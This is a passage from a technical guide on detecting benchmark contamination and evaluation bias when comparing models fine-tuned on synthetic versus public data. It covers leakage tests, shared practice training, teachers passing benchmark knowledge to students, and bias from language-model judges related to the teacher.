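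Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics. The model's MATH-500 score still rose noticeably, while Llama's did not. Much of the rise came from format, because the base model scored far lower with its official chat template than without it, and training mostly raised its score to the level it had reached without the template.

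Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to a rule in the training method that stops rewarding changes once a token's probability has moved by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it both ways. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, above any possible probability, so the rule never limits an increase. Random rewards therefore tend to raise probabilities that are already high, including those of memorized answers.

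As a check, they generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement on them. They take this to rule out the explanation that Qwen2.5 is simply good at mathematics. That goes a little too far, because long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The completion results are stronger evidence that the model had seen the competition problems than the training results are that this exposure affected its scores.

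If random rewards can raise a MATH score, a modest rise after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the data taught mathematics, even though the answers in an SFT dataset, unlike random rewards, carry information. Guha and colleagues compared 62 question sources by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their tests included 500 MATH questions. Some of the differences between mathematics sources could therefore reflect how well each one drew out solutions the model already remembered.

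### Looking for traces in a trained model

Completion tests are useful when developers withhold their training data, because they need only the model and the benchmark. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, applied two related measures to 31 models. One is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of t tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

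Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. For the other measure, the program picks five points in a question and its solution, has the model continue from each, and counts how often the next few tokens (five in one version) match the original exactly.

A text may be easy to predict without having been in the training data. Xu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT reword each benchmark three times and measured how much worse the models were at predicting the new versions. In one example, a model correctly predicts 38.47% of the five-token runs in the original questions and 21.52% in the reworded ones, a relative fall of 44%. Because ChatGPT's wording might be harder to predict, they calculated the fall separately for the benchmark's training and test questions and subtracted the test result from the training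 result. A large positive difference suggests that the model was trained on the training questions. A difference near zero can mean that it was trained on both sets or on neither.

By this method, about half of the 31 models may have used the training questions of GSM8K or MATH. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly predicted all five runs in 223 GSM8K training questions, 67 MATH training questions and 25 MATH test questions. If it had an independent 21.5% chance of predicting each run, it would get all five right in about one question in 2,200. Stock phrases make some texts much more predictable, but they are unlikely to explain 223 cases in a sample of at most 3,000.

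The next-words test can miss even a complete leak. Aquila2-34B had accidentally been trained on the whole GSM8K test set, yet it kept predicting "The answer is" where the benchmark has a row of hash signs, probably because its training copies were in a different format. This weakness matters especially for the synthetic arm, because synthetic data usually reword their sources.

Xu and colleagues note that no single threshold for leakage suits all models. Comparing two arms is easier because their shared base model provides a reference. The team can measure how much each arm's perplexity falls, relative to the base model, on original answers and on reworded ones. If only the synthetic arm improves much more on the original answers than on the reworded ones, the synthetic data probably contained some of the originals. Perplexity on answers works well here because SFT usually trains the model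 only on responses. In a trial with Mistral-7B, deliberate leakage through SFT showed up more strongly in this measure than leakage through pretraining did. The next-words test, which also covers the questions, showed the reverse.

CoDeC, the method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), needs no reworded copies. For each item x, the program records the model's average log-probability for the item's tokens, first alone and then with another item from the same benchmark in front:

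Δ(x) = log-probability with the other item − log-probability alone.

The score is the percentage of questions for which Δ, the change in the model's confidence when another item is added as an example, is negative. The program averages Δ over five random choices of the added item. If the average is negative for 700 of 1,000 questions, the score is 70%. An example normally helps a model predict similar text, but if the model already knows the benchmark, the example helps little and may interfere. A model that has practised many questions similar to the benchmark's might also gain little from an example, so a high score could reflect familiarity with such questions as well as exposure to the benchmark itself.

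Such traces can fade with further training, so finding none is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. ConStat avoids this weakness by testing for an inflated score instead of memorized text.

### Giving both arms the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training that familiarizes a model with a benchmark "training on the test task", and they don't consider it malpractice. Developers have to turn a model that predicts text into one that answers questions, and their knowledge of the tests inevitably influences how they do this. The researchers compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. A ban on training for benchmarks would be hard to enforce, so the researchers propose giving every model the same training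 for a benchmark before testing it.

They tested this correction by creating an unfair advantage and then trying to remove it. They fine-tuned copies of older base models on task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After they trained both groups on the task data, the leads shrank to 0.6 points. The task data doesn't have to come from the same source as the test. Training on MMLU's practice set reduced newer models' lead on a multiple-choice version of ARC from 12.0 points to 1.4.

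In the running example, the team would train both finished arms on the same practice set, with the same settings, and test them again. Suppose the synthetic arm's score rises from 66 to 70 and the public arm's from 60 to 69. One explanation is that the synthetic data had mainly provided practice with the test's format, and the public arm has now had that practice too. But the practice set may also have taught the public arm a skill that the synthetic arm already had, in which case the correction has erased a real advantage. This is a serious risk when the practice set is large. For GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 600,000 mathematics examples, 60 times as many as in a 10,000-example arm. That much extra training could also overwrite what the arms had learned from their own data.

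A lead that remains after the correction is therefore good evidence that the synthetic arm had an advantage beyond practice, but a lead that disappears is ambiguous. Testing the arms repeatedly during the extra training can help resolve the ambiguity, because a model usually needs far fewer examples to learn an answer format than to learn a subject. It can also help to use practice questions that share the test's format but not its subject, such as multiple-choice questions about films before a chemistry test.

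Changing the test's format requires no extra training, so it cannot erase anything the model has learned. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lettered options from MMLU and scored models by which answer text they found most likely, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. If the synthetic arm's lead falls similarly, the lead probably came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

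Giving both arms the same practice may also reduce differences in how well they recall answers from pretraining, since training on similar questions was enough to bring out such answers in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. Shared practice would not remove exposure that one arm got from its own dataset.

### Teachers that know the test

A teacher's outputs depend on everything it has learned, including any benchmark it has trained on. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, showed how far this can go with very small models. They trained a two-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on the 198 test questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, until it scored 95%. This model then became the teacher for an untrained copy of the same design, the student, which practised only on medical exam questions. The student's loss was

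L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft,

where L_hard measures how far the student is from the correct medical answers and L_soft how far it is from the scores that the teacher gives to every option. With α = 0, the teacher has no influence, and the student scored 25.8% on GPQA, about the same as guessing. With α = 0.1 it scored 48.5%, and with α = 1 about 74%. It still scored 50% when the researchers replaced all the medical answer options with identical strings of the letter "a". The student could not have learned much science from those questions, so the teacher's scores must have carried information about GPQA.

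The effect was much weaker in larger and more modern models. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student reached 39.4% with a teacher that scored 100%, but the researchers give no score for the same student with a clean teacher. The method also differs from ordinary SFT on synthetic data, in which the student trains only on the teacher's text and not on its token probabilities.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested text as well. They trained teachers from the Qwen3 and Gemma families on the main GPQA set, which includes the Diamond questions. The teachers then answered 3,000 general questions from Dolly, and students from the same families trained on the answers. These are the students' scores on GPQA Diamond:

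| Student | Before (%) | After training on the teacher's Dolly answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemma-4B | 29.3 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 25.3 | 29.8 |

The four students gained 4.8 points on average. When a teacher without the GPQA training wrote the answers, Qwen3-0.6B stayed at 26.3%, so extra training on Dolly does not explain that model's gain. But its five-point gain amounts to only ten questions, and the standard error is about 4.5 points if the two scores are independent. The researchers also ran most conditions with only one seed. All four students improved, which is moderately good evidence of an effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

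The experiment also does not show that the students learned answers to particular questions. The teachers' training covered GPQA's format and subject matter as well, and the students could have learned some of that. A teacher trained only on the GPQA questions outside the Diamond set would help distinguish the two explanations.

A parallel experiment with ARC gives clearer evidence. Those teachers trained only on ARC's training questions, so they had no test answers to pass on. Qwen3-0.6B still rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on such a teacher's Dolly answers, compared with 49.2% after training on a clean teacher's. That eight-point difference is about four standard errors on ARC's 1,172 harder questions, leaving aside variation between training runs. The two Gemma students gained less than a point. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that these students had little room to improve. That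 fits Gemma-4B, which started at 89%, but not Gemma-2B, which started at 78%, since Qwen3-1.7B gained more than four points from 74%.

Of the four parts of a score gain, the ARC result shows familiarity passing through a teacher, and the GPQA result may also include exposure. Familiarity can pass through even when the training data looks completely unrelated to the test. Qwen3-0.6B also improved on ARC after training only on lists of numbers written by the ARC teacher, scoring 56.3%, compared with 47.4% after training on a clean teacher's lists. On GPQA, the same comparison showed a difference of only three questions.

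No search for test items could detect this. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of its model-written documents shared a 10-gram with a benchmark. This is good evidence that the documents contain few copied questions, but it doesn't show what the teacher knew. The transfer may be weaker between unrelated models, however. According to earlier work that Mansurov and colleagues cite, traits passed through lists of numbers only when the teacher and student shared a base model, which is not the case when a team trains Llama on GPT-4's answers.

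Studies of word-for-word memorization are more reassuring, though their results are inconsistent. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a student to match a teacher's probabilities on a million web passages. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher could complete but an ordinarily trained model of the student's size could not, the student could complete 18 (0.9%). Training on text written by the teacher passed on 2.7 times as many such passages as training on its probabilities, which is probably still a small share. In translation, by contrast, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* that students trained on a teacher's output reproduced more of the original training data than same-sized models trained on that data directly.

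These studies measure exact recall, but a model needs much less to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. A teacher can also write out a test question and its solution from memory. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that when a teacher recites its training data, any student trained on those outputs is exposed to that data. In that case, at least, the question is in the synthetic set, where a search may find it.

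Teachers now influence base models as well. NVIDIA trained the base models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* on 1 trillion tokens to match the probabilities of larger Nemotron models. Searching that text for benchmark questions would not show what the larger models had learned from their own training data.

The team can test the teacher's contribution by having a second teacher from another family answer the same instructions. The team should choose teachers that score about equally on fresh questions, with only one showing signs of having seen the benchmark. If the synthetic arm leads by six points with the exposed teacher and two with the other, that exposure is a likely cause of the difference. If the teachers differed in ability, the same result could mean that the exposed teacher writes better answers.

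### Judges related to the teacher

AlpacaEval and other tests of open-ended requests use a language model as the judge. If the judge is also the teacher, it may score the synthetic arm higher because the student has picked up the judge's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found this bias when the teacher and judge were the same model. According to the paper, the bias can also arise when one model was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or when both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

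For the main experiment, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of the same base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge. For students i and j, the bias score is the average of two terms:

½ × [ (W(i, i) − W(i, j)) / (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) + (W(j, j) − W(j, i)) / (W(j, j) + W(j, i)) ].

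If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. These are the results, averaged over the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks:

| Teachers that also acted as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

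In a symmetrical case, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher judges. If an impartial judge would have called the students equal, each teacher has added about 12 points to its own student's win rate, which is more than enough to give a synthetic arm a convincing lead. The public arm has no corresponding advantage if people wrote its responses.

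The bias is not universal, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly disagreed about each other's students. The score measures only disagreement between judges. Gemini may reward something in a response that GPT-4o does not, and without human verdicts we can't tell which judge is closer to what users want. Either way, a lead that depends on choosing the teacher as judge is poor evidence of better data.

Li and colleagues found that the bias grew as they raised the share of synthetic examples in the training set from 10% to 70%. It was larger for small students and on subjective questions. The judges were also poor at recognizing their own students' responses, so asking them to do so would not be a reliable check.

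Judges can also favour attractive formatting and, as the AlpacaEval results for LLaMA 13B suggested, long answers, regardless of the teacher. Length is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for it and still gave bias scores of 18% to 20% for the pairs that included Gemini. The team can reduce both biases by comparing responses of similar length and removing headings and bullet points before judging.

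A related judge can also affect the training data. NVIDIA used one Gemma model to translate documents into Indian languages, score the translations and decide which to keep. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that the model may favour its own translations. If a team filters only its synthetic set in this way and then uses the same model as the judge in the final test, the student will have been trained on examples selected with the help of that judge.

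The team should therefore use judges from at least two model families unrelated to the teacher and report each judge's results separately. If the synthetic arm wins 62% of comparisons with its teacher as judge but only 51% with the others, human raters should compare a sample of the responses without knowing which arm they came from. For requests with a checkable answer, such as a calculation or a working program, the team can score the answer directly without a judge.
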